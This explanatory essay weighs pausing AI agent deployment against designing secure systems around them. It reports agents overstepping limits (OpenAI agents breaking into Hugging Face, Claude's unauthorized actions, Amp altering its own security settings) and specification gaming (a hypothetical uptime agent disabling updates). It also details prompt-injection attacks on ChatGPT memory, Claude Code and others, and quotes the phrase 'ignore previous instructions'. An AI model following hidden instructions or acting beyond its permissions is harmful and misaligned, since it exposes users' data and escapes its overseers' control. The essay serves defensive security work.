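# Securing AI Agents: Pausing Deployment or Designing Systems Carefully

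## AI agents, how they fail, and the two responses

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write and run software, and handle correspondence. The tools make agents useful, but they also make mistakes more harmful. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have sent a message or deleted a file by the time the user sees the mistake.

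Some critics conclude that companies should withdraw agents, or delay their release, until the agents are trustworthy. Many security researchers would rather assume that the model will sometimes fail and design the surrounding software so that a bad decision does little harm. This is the design-first position. How much the two positions conflict depends on what goes wrong inside an agent, which is easier to see by following one through a small job.

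### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest email from an accountant and draft a reply. The agent consists mainly of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model and holds the user's login to the mail server. The program first assembles a single block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools (search the mailbox, open a message, save a draft) and the user's request.

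The model cannot access the mailbox itself. It can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to use with it. Here the tool is the mailbox search and the value is the accountant's address. The program recognises the format and runs the search. A second tool call opens the newest message, and the program adds the full text of that message to the block and sends the longer block back to the model. The model then writes the summary and a last tool call containing the draft, which the program saves for the user to review.

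*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Opening the email is retrieval. Saving a draft is a mild form of execution, and sending it would be a more serious one. The survey also describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. An attack on a simple chatbot can only run from the user's input to the model's output. An agent that chooses its own steps, reads arbitrary web pages and keeps a memory between sessions can do far more, but it also gives an attacker many more ways in.

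In the email job, the accountant's message, which an outsider wrote, ended up in the same block of text as the user's own request. Nothing changed in the mailbox until the program carried out a tool call, so the program could have blocked the call instead.

### Three causes of harm

An outside attacker is the most familiar cause. For example, an attacker might send the user an email with instructions, in white text on a white background, to find recent password-reset messages and forward them to a certain address. The user doesn't see the instructions, but the model receives them with the rest of the email. If the model then makes the matching tool calls, the attacker has used the agent to steal the user's messages. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Kim and colleagues list real cases, including attacks that reached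 private code repositories on GitHub and attacks on web agents that exposed users' bank accounts.

Agents can make mistakes without an attacker. If the user has two contacts called Maria, the agent might address the draft, with the tax return attached, to the wrong one. Its summary might also include a figure that isn't in the email. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote in 2026, attributes such invented details to training. Developers typically train models to produce text resembling what people rated highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond the model's knowledge.

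In other cases the agent works competently towards a goal its operator did not intend. The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the stated measure but defeats its purpose. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents pursuing evaluation tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no outside attacker directing them.

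These causes require different changes to the model: more resistance to manipulation, better accuracy or better-aligned goals. But they can be hard to tell apart from outside. When an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, the log may not show whether the cause was a stranger's hidden text, a confusion of names or a badly chosen goal. In each case, the harm occurred through a tool call that a program carried out.

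### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Software engineers have faced a problem similar to prompt injection before. For years, many websites built their database queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a name field could make the database run it. The fix was the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains.

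Language models have no such cure, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that the model follows instructions only from the first two. The post gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it for interview.

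Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside material with tags, and scanning incoming text for known attacks. Each method adds a distinction between instructions and data that the models themselves don't make. David C recommends some of these methods, but warns that attackers can endlessly reword phrases like "ignore previous instructions" to get past a filter. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, including Earlence Fernandes and Somesh Jha, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. It bases this on a long run of broken defences, first in image recognition and then in language models, but does not prove it.

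A rule that an agent must ignore every instruction in outside material would disable much of what people use agents for. If an accountant's email says "please send the signed form by Friday", a useful reply has to act on that. An agent that learns from a web page how to operate an unfamiliar service is also following instructions it found in data.

David C suggests thinking of the problem as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user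 named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output there.

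The email agent is a deputy in the same position, with the user's authority over the mailbox and a stranger's words in its input. Hardy's engineers could rewrite their compiler so that every write specified which authority it used, but with a model there is no dependable way to tell whose words led to a given tool call. This is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". He repeats a rule from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not have that right either.

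### The vocabulary of system security

Rules like these belong to an old branch of computer security that studies how to build safe systems from unreliable parts. Six of its terms come up often in discussions of agents.

| Term | Meaning | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | An explicit statement of which actions and flows of information are allowed | A phone app's permissions: camera yes, contacts no |
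| Reference monitor | The component that checks each requested action against the policy and permits or refuses it | The part of an operating system that decides whether a program may open a file |
| Complete mediation | Checking every request, with no route around the check | A website that checks the visitor's login on every private page, even when the visitor types the page's address directly |
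| Least privilege | Giving a component only the access its task needs | Android prevents one app from directly opening files that belong to another |
| Information flow control | Labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go | A phone system that lets an app use the owner's location but not send it to an outside server unless anonymised |
| Trusted computing base | The parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold | The operating system, whose file permissions mean nothing once an attacker has altered it |

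A policy for the email agent might allow it to read messages and save drafts, but not to send or delete anything. The reference monitor would be code between the model's tool calls and the mail server. The United States' standard for such a component, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires it to be tamperproof, to check every request, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Least privilege would go further and give the agent a login that cannot send mail. Complete mediation would fail if the agent also had a command line from which it could contact the mail server directly, because those requests would bypass the monitor.

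Information flow control deals with a subtler attack. Suppose the hidden text contains an instruction to include the balance from the user's latest bank statement in the agent's reply. Opening the statement and saving a draft are both permitted, so only a rule about where the statement's contents may go would catch the combination. The trusted computing base of this system includes the monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them, but not the model.

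### Degrees of restraint

Proposals to hold agents back vary widely in what they would stop. The most drastic is a recall of products already on sale, which Marcus (2026) calls for in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, comparing current agents to a car with defective brakes. The research firm Gartner proposed a narrower block on one class of product, advising companies to keep AI browsers off their networks for now. The six agencies would let organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

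Other restraints apply to model developers. A company can delay a model's release or release it to a few partners first. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken such steps. A company can also delay training. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents. The company later postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

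A deployment pause means withdrawing agents, or not putting them into use, until a stated condition is met. The recall is a deployment pause, since Marcus wants agents off the market until their makers can fix them. A temporary block on AI browsers is also one, but only for that product and the companies that adopt the block. The restriction to low-risk work pauses deployment only for the tasks it rules out. Delaying a release keeps one new model out of use while its predecessors keep running. A delay in training is not a deployment pause, because it may affect which agents exist next year but does nothing about those already in use. Underhill (2026), in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*, points out that security staff have to protect the agents already running in their organisations while AI leaders debate a slowdown.

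### The design-first position

The case for design starts from how operating systems treat the programs they run. An operating system confines each program and checks its requests, because it has to withstand hostile programs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same approach to AI models. Nobody can yet guarantee what a model will decide, but its decisions do damage only when they become actions, and software can check actions before they happen. If a policy forbids the agent to send any mail and a monitor enforces it, the monitor blocks the message whether the agent was acting on a hidden instruction, a mixed-up name or an unintended goal. Developers can add this protection to products already in use, without waiting for a solution to prompt injection or alignment. Security then does not depend on the model, although a better model makes the policy easier to enforce.

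This argument is strong, but it holds only if someone writes the right policy, the monitor works, and the agent has no way around the monitor. A policy over actions also does not prevent every harm. For example, a draft containing an invented figure breaks no rule, and an inattentive user may send it. The researchers limit their claim to prohibited actions and leave hallucination and deception within models to others.

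They dispute the belief that a well-trained model is enough protection, and someone could accept every step of their case and still want agents off the market until developers have built such systems. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* describes abandoning language models as the only sure way to avoid prompt injection, then dismisses that as no longer really possible. But the choice can differ from one use to another. David C asks for safeguards outside the model and adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The agencies combine their restriction to low-risk tasks with graduated autonomy, in which an organisation gradually widens an agent's access and independence as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Marcus told an interviewer in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue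 fuel calls for regulation* that industry standards should require companies to monitor their agents and use the best available sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach.

The two responses are also connected because careful system design could help determine when a pause should end. A pause that ends only when no one can fool the model could last indefinitely if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Engineers could instead meet a condition on the surrounding system, such as having every tool call pass through a tested monitor, and an outside inspector could check that they had.

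## The argument that agent security is a systems problem

The most explicit case for the design-first position is *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, first published in May 2026 and since revised. It draws on eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege and complete mediation, that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had already urged developers to apply those principles to agents in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. In their design, a long-lived agent that knows the user's details hands each job to a temporary agent, gives it only the data the job needs and discards it afterwards. The 2026 paper adds an analysis of eleven attacks on agents and a list of things nobody yet knows how to build.

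### The argument in four steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can rely on a model to resist every attempt to manipulate it.
2. Engineers have built secure systems out of unreliable parts for decades.
3. A model's decisions take effect only through actions, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and software outside the model can check those actions before they happen.
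4. Developers should therefore treat the model as untrusted and enforce security limits in the system around it.

Calling a model untrusted means that the argument for the system's security must not assume anything about how the model behaves. The model need not be hostile, but the agent's reference monitor has to withstand anything the model requests, as an operating system has to withstand a hostile program. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. If the model requests a forbidden action and the monitor refuses, the system has remained secure.

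The first premise is empirical, and there is now considerable evidence about it. The second is true, but it doesn't show that the old techniques fit agents, and much of the paper covers cases where they don't. Most of the practical difficulty is in the third, which requires both complete mediation and the right rules.

### The ChatGPT memory attack

ChatGPT's memory feature keeps information about a user from one conversation to the next. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to abuse it in the macOS app. Hidden instructions in a web page or document could make ChatGPT save an attacker's text as a memory. From then on, the app would send the user's conversations to the attacker's server, even after the user closed the malicious page. It did this by requesting an invisible image from a web address that contained the stolen text.

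The researchers see this as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that an attacker must not be able to alter the trusted computing base. ChatGPT presumably treats its memories as a reliable record of what the user wants, yet a stranger could write to them through a web page. The attack also violated secure information flow, because it sent private conversations to an outside server.

The main paper doesn't set out a remedy for this attack, but a 2025 paper by an overlapping group of researchers does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues) suggests that the app should clean any text before saving it as a memory, or at least ask the user to approve it, and should not automatically load remote content from untrusted sources. If the app only asked for approval, a hijacked conversation could still leak its own contents, but the attack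 would not persist into later conversations. Blocking remote content would stop the stolen text from leaving by that route, though without the other safeguard a false memory could persist and distort ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's fix was closer to the second rule. ChatGPT now runs an extra check on the addresses it connects to, which makes theft harder but not impossible, because nobody can list every safe address on the web. Developers often leave such judgements to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into categories, and classifiers make mistakes.

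### The Claude Code data leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. In an attack that Rehberger published in August 2025, a code file contained hidden instructions for the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a standard command for testing whether another computer responds. To contact a computer by name, ping first looks up the name, and that request can reach a server controlled by the name's owner. An attacker who owns the name can therefore receive a secret placed inside it.

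Anthropic had anticipated this kind of theft, so Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. But its developers had exempted ping. Christodorescu and colleagues count this as a violation of secure information flow and of least privilege, since the agent did not need access to every command with any arguments at all times. They would restrict the arguments so that ping and similar commands could contact only trusted domains or ones the user had approved.

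In this case the check ran, but its policy was wrong. A list of safe commands depends on its author knowing what each command can do. A rule about information flow would have been more robust. For example, a rule that barred the agent from sending anything to an unapproved domain after reading the keys would also cover commands that nobody had thought to list, provided that the monitor could observe all of them.

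### What the eleven attacks have in common

The paper's summary table marks which of five principles each attack violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow and the human weak link, which requires designers to allow for people who approve the wrong thing or misconfigure a system. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow, so the table below lists only the other principles. The proposed defences come from Christodorescu and colleagues.

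| Attack | What went wrong | Other principles marked | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | An email led it to hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | Clean links; ask before using sensitive data |
| Devin (coding agent), exposed port | It made its file system public | Least privilege | Limit which ports the tool can open |
| ChatGPT memory | A web page planted a lasting memory | Tamper resistance | Approve memories; block remote content |
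| Amp (coding agent) | It changed its own security settings | Tamper resistance | Lock the settings file |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file ran code that stole a login token | Complete mediation | Keep uploaded text apart from web code |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Command-line tools printed codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation | Remove dangerous codes from output |
| ChatGPT Operator (web agent) | It copied personal data to an attacker's page | Human weak link | Sandboxing or information flow control |
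| Devin, secret leaks | It sent passwords and keys to an outside server | Least privilege | Block unknown servers; deny access to secrets by default |
| Cursor (code editor) | A support ticket led it to leak credentials | Least privilege | Limit access to the current project |
| Claude Code | It leaked keys through a permitted command | Least privilege | Restrict the command to approved domains |
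| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to paste in and run a command | Least privilege, human weak link | Require consent to copy from browser to terminal |

The paper's table marks least privilege for six attacks, complete mediation for three, and tamper resistance and the human weak link for two each. The accompanying text doesn't always match. It adds least privilege to the ChatGPT memory attack, because the app could contact any server at any time, and complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor attack. The table marks the human weak link for the Operator attack, but the text names only information flow as a violation. Based on the text, the totals would be seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for the human weak link.

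None of this changes the score of eleven out of eleven for information flow, but it is less striking than it looks because the researchers apply the principle broadly. For the exposed port, they say Devin violated it by accepting instructions from an unknown source, which nearly describes prompt injection itself. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's own published work, and he co-authored the companion paper. The cases show that familiar principles describe these failures well, but not how common each failure is.

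It is also easier to write a rule after an attack than before it. The researchers admit that several of the defences are incomplete. For Copilot, they expect cleaning links and asking for approval to leave gaps. For Operator, they reject asking the user to confirm every page visit, because users lack the patience and expertise. The controls the researchers would prefer don't yet exist for language models.

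### Three mechanisms and their open problems

The researchers expect three mechanisms to stop a large fraction of attacks like these. All three closely resemble mechanisms in ordinary software, but applying them to a language model raises unsolved problems.

One open problem is how to separate instructions from data. Modern processors let an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so an attacker who writes something into memory cannot simply make the machine run it. A language model's context has no such regions. The researchers ask what separation would mean, formally, for a language model, and whether anyone could build a useful model that provably respected it. Separation would also require a reliable rule for exceptions, since useful agents have to follow some of the instructions they find. Web browsers manage a similar problem with the scripts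 that pages load as they run, but a browser usually knows which site a script came from and can confine it, whereas the origin of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish.

Even perfect separation of instructions and data would not stop every attack. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model is to act on data, the data must influence what it does. If a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, an agent that pays it will send the money to the wrong account, even though the invoice contains no hidden instruction for the agent to ignore.

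Another mechanism is to generate a least-privilege policy for each task and verify that it is correct. The developer of a phone app knows what it does and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent has no fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The tightest policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change. By then the agent may have read text from strangers, and a program that works out the new permissions from the agent's whole context could be influenced by instructions in that text. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

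The user's request has to be translated into formal rules. Using another language model, the obvious candidate, would put a language model back into the trusted computing base. The researchers would prefer a translation that software can verify. If N is the request in ordinary language and P is the formal policy, the translation is correct when, in every situation the agent can reach, P permits an action exactly when N authorises it. But N often leaves unclear whether an action is authorised. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data doesn't specify which data are sensitive. The researchers therefore propose looking for weaker guarantees, such as a limit on how far P can diverge from N, but these are also open problems.

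The policy also has to apply at a level where actions have a recognisable meaning. A browser agent clicks and types, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish a purchase from a change of font size. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the two actions look different. Predicting the right policy from the user's request remains unsolved.

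Information flow control is the third mechanism, and it is useful where an agent has a good reason to hold a secret. A coding agent may need a key to upload finished software to a company's server. Access control can only grant or refuse the key. Information flow control could let the key travel to that server and nowhere else. In ordinary programs, software can follow labels as values combine. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries every label that went in:

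labels(output) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ … ∪ labels(input n)

Once an email agent has read a bank statement and a stranger's message, everything it writes counts as both confidential and untrusted, even "Thanks, see you on Friday". A strict policy would then block all its replies. This problem is called label explosion. One proposed solution is to estimate how much each input affected an action, for example by checking whether the action changes when the input is removed. Another is to let people authorise particular exceptions, though this means interrupting them more often. Some designs, including CaMeL, avoid part of the mixing by fixing the agent's plan before it reads outside material.

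### Could better models be enough?

These defenses would be unnecessary if prompt injection stopped working on models, and models have quickly become better at resisting it. In July 2026 Anthropic published test results for its Claude Opus 5 model, including a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous version. In a separate test of web browsing with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The title of The Decoder's article, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, gives the optimistic reading. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for later Anthropic models, reports that resistance has improved further.

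The researchers accept that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But they argue that a model should never be the only barrier. Instructions in natural language are ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what the user has authorised will sometimes be wrong. The same model can also respond differently to the same request, and a small change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance.

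The browsing result itself partly supports the design-first position. Without the added safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The safeguards that reduced this to zero were probes that inspect incoming material and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A check on outgoing tool calls is much of what design-first proponents ask for, although a classifier is less predictable than a fixed rule. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of about 2% could produce that result one time in twenty.

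### Small failure rates and many attempts

Christodorescu and colleagues make a related point about monitors that are themselves language models. Such a monitor might correctly refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time, but attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the defence holds through 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%. In general, for a failure rate p and n attempts, it is

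1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts from about 63% to about 10%. But an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%. Making many attempts can be easy, as Anthropic notes, because one malicious web page can reach every agent that reads it. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts is therefore not secure if attackers can try as often as they like.

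Real attempts are not independent, however, and published measurements show how much this matters. The table compares the formula with figures for an older Anthropic model, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and with Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
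| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, with probes | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 4 of 40 scenarios (10%) |

The 63% measured for Opus 4.5 matches the earlier example only by coincidence. The formula predicts too many failures each time, most likely because weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios, which fail repeatedly while others resist almost every attack. It therefore overstates the danger to a typical target and understates the danger to a weak one, and an operator may not know in advance which kind they have.

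Attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports campaigns of up to 500 rounds in which an automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a test that stopped after 200 rounds would have given them a perfect score. A filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, these were direct attacks by a user, not hidden instructions to an agent, and checking text for a known secret is much easier than judging an action.

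### Recent tests with adaptive attackers

A public competition with human attackers supports the same conclusion. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The organisers call their figures an upper bound on the vulnerability they tested, not an estimate of real-world attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

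Later models resist human attackers better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note that attacks from this competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also tested seven models against automated attackers of increasing strength. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the weaker attackers in all or nearly all of 100 scenarios. The strongest attacker succeeded against it in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320 it was allowed. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each resisted in only one scenario.

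The results look worse than they would in an ordinary deployment because the team switched off Google's protections outside the model, and because the attackers only had to trigger a harmless, irrelevant action, which looks less suspicious than a theft. But the design is reasonable for measuring whether models follow a stranger's instructions at all, which was the team's aim. The results also show that a model's resistance depends on who is attacking it, so a model that scores well can still fail against better attackers later. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

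Wider surveys show that protection is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models of various ages, found that without added defences, about a fifth of attacked runs ended in compromise on average.

This evidence supports a moderate form of the first premise, that developers should not rely on the model alone when a single failure would be serious and attackers can keep trying. It does not establish the researchers' stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside a model. In the Schneier on Security post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier treats prevention as impossible in general but acknowledges rapid progress in specific cases. A reader commented that nobody has proved the impossibility, and that models with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart.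 The reader has a point, but operators have to protect the models they have now.

Software outside the model can fail too, as the ping command showed. The researchers prefer it because people can read a policy to find out why the monitor allowed an action, and can check the policy and the monitor against a specification. Tightening the rules also never allows an action they already forbade, as long as the monitor keeps working, whereas retraining a model offers no comparable assurance. A separate objection, that sufficiently capable agents will break out of whatever contains them, became pressing after the break-in at Hugging Face.

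### Limits of the claim

The claim holds only if the policy is correct and nothing can bypass the monitor. The researchers mean it to cover prohibited actions from any cause, but the attacks they analyse all involve outside adversaries. They set aside broader questions of existential risk.

A policy that judges each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Encrypting files and deleting old copies are both routine, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that agent security is a systems problem and argues that checks on single actions are too narrow, because security depends on an agent's behaviour over time and on how its components interact. Information flow control covers some of these cases, since labels persist across steps. It would not obviously catch the ransomware attack, because no data has to leave the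 machine.

### From "design is necessary" to "a pause is unnecessary"

If the argument succeeds, it shows that secure agents require careful system design. The paper does not argue that a deployment pause is unnecessary, and that conclusion would require a further premise, that adequate design is available now. The paper itself gives reasons to doubt this premise. The researchers expect their three mechanisms to eliminate a large fraction of attacks only once someone has solved the problems they list. A critic who wants agents off the market could cite those problems as evidence.

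Products already in use give another way to test the missing premise. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, and three similar systems. Each was the most popular project in its group, and one of the four groups makes security a primary goal. Several of the protections failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted material into one shared context, and none kept the output of one tool from influencing the next. They also ran the code that controlled access to files with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could get past the access controls.

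These findings leave some hope for the design-first position. Pirch and colleagues judge that well-known techniques from operating systems could fix many of the flaws, and one of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, already runs the whole agent inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic. However, they also consider some capabilities insecure by design, and they found that running these agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. Most people who install a personal assistant lack both the knowledge and the time. The study left out coding agents and hosted services, which may be more secure because their makers control the environment more tightly.

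The case for a pause also assumes that the harm it prevents outweighs the useful work it stops. Zhang and colleagues recall an old joke by the computer security expert Robert Morris, whose rules for a secure computer were not to own one, not to power it on and not to use it. They argue that people avoid or disable security measures they find too burdensome, and people could evade a ban on agents for the same reason.

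Whether an adequate design is available depends on the agent's job. If an agent only reads one mailbox and saves drafts, an administrator can write and enforce a short, fixed list of permitted actions today. An agent told to manage someone's finances across any website would require a reliable way to translate a vague request into exact permissions, and a way to track confidential data through the model. Neither exists yet, so the researchers' own reasoning supports waiting to deploy such an agent.

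## CaMeL: enforcing security rules outside the model

A short list of permitted actions can protect an agent that only reads mail and saves drafts, but most agents have to combine several tools and act on what they read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes CaMeL, a design for protecting these agents. CaMeL uses one model to decide what to do and another, which has no tools, to read text from strangers. The first model never sees that text. Because of this division, the design doesn't depend on a model that can resist hidden instructions.

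### How the parts fit together

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design and a flaw that the DeepMind team found in it.

In both designs, a privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the contents of an email or web page. In CaMeL, this model writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Hidden instructions cannot influence the plan because the model finishes it before the agent opens anything.

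When a step needs information from untrusted text, such as an address from an email, the program passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer in the format the plan specifies. The program stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees its value.

The flaw in the 2023 design was that the quarantined model could return a false answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes might trick the quarantined model into returning their own address instead. The agent would then follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

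CaMeL addresses this with a custom interpreter that runs the plan line by line. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a security policy, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. The DeepMind team calls these labels capabilities, hence the name CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which were tokens that granted access to a file. The interpreter is the system's reference monitor, and it achieves complete mediation as long as neither model has another route to the tools.

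### An outsider on the invitation list

Suppose a user's colleague, Priya, forwards a supplier's message and adds the time of a budget meeting and a list of attendees. The user asks the agent to add the meeting from Priya's latest email to the calendar and invite the people she lists. The supplier's message contains hidden instructions to also invite mallory@outside.example and email the latest board minutes to that address.

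An unprotected agent reads all of this in the same block of text as the user's request. If its model follows the hidden text, the agent finds the minutes, sends them to Mallory and adds her to the meeting. All three are ordinary tool calls, and the user might notice only an unfamiliar name on the invitation.

In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the request, and writes a plan like this one:

```
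email = get_latest_email(sender="Priya")
meeting = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the title, time and attendees' addresses", email)
create_event(title=meeting.title,
             time=meeting.time,
             attendees=meeting.attendees)
```

The board minutes are safe, because no line of the plan opens or sends them and nothing in the email can add one. The invitation is harder to protect, since the plan does involve inviting whoever the email names. Suppose the hidden text fools the quarantined model, which returns the addresses of two colleagues, Sam and Lee, along with Mallory's. The interpreter has by then attached these labels:

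| Value | Source | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| "Priya" | The user's request | Yes |
| email | The mailbox, including text from outsiders | No |
| meeting.title, meeting.time | The quarantined model, working from the email | No |
| meeting.attendees | The quarantined model, working from the email | No |

The interpreter now checks the policy for creating events. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mainly by researchers at Nvidia, gives a simplified version of CaMeL's calendar rule, which allows an event if all the attendees are trusted. Whoever writes the policy has to decide what "trusted" means. If it covers only addresses that the user typed, even Sam's address fails, because it came from an email. If it also covers every address in the company's staff directory, Sam and Lee pass, but Mallory fails because that address came from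 an email and isn't in the directory. The interpreter then refuses the whole call, so nobody receives an invitation until the user approves Mallory or corrects the list.

The rule does not check the title or the time, although they came from the same email. Hidden text could therefore move the meeting to the wrong day, and CaMeL would allow it. The design guarantees that outsiders cannot add steps to the plan and that each step obeys the policy, but the agent may still use false information, or the privileged model may misinterpret the request.

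### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test defences like CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that two of CaMeL's designers helped to create. It simulates applications such as email, a calendar and cloud storage, and marks places in their data where an attacker could plant text. Each security test combines a user task, such as adding an event to a calendar, with an attacker's goal, such as stealing the user's credit card details. Software then inspects the simulated applications to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. Running the same user tasks without an attack shows how useful the agent is.

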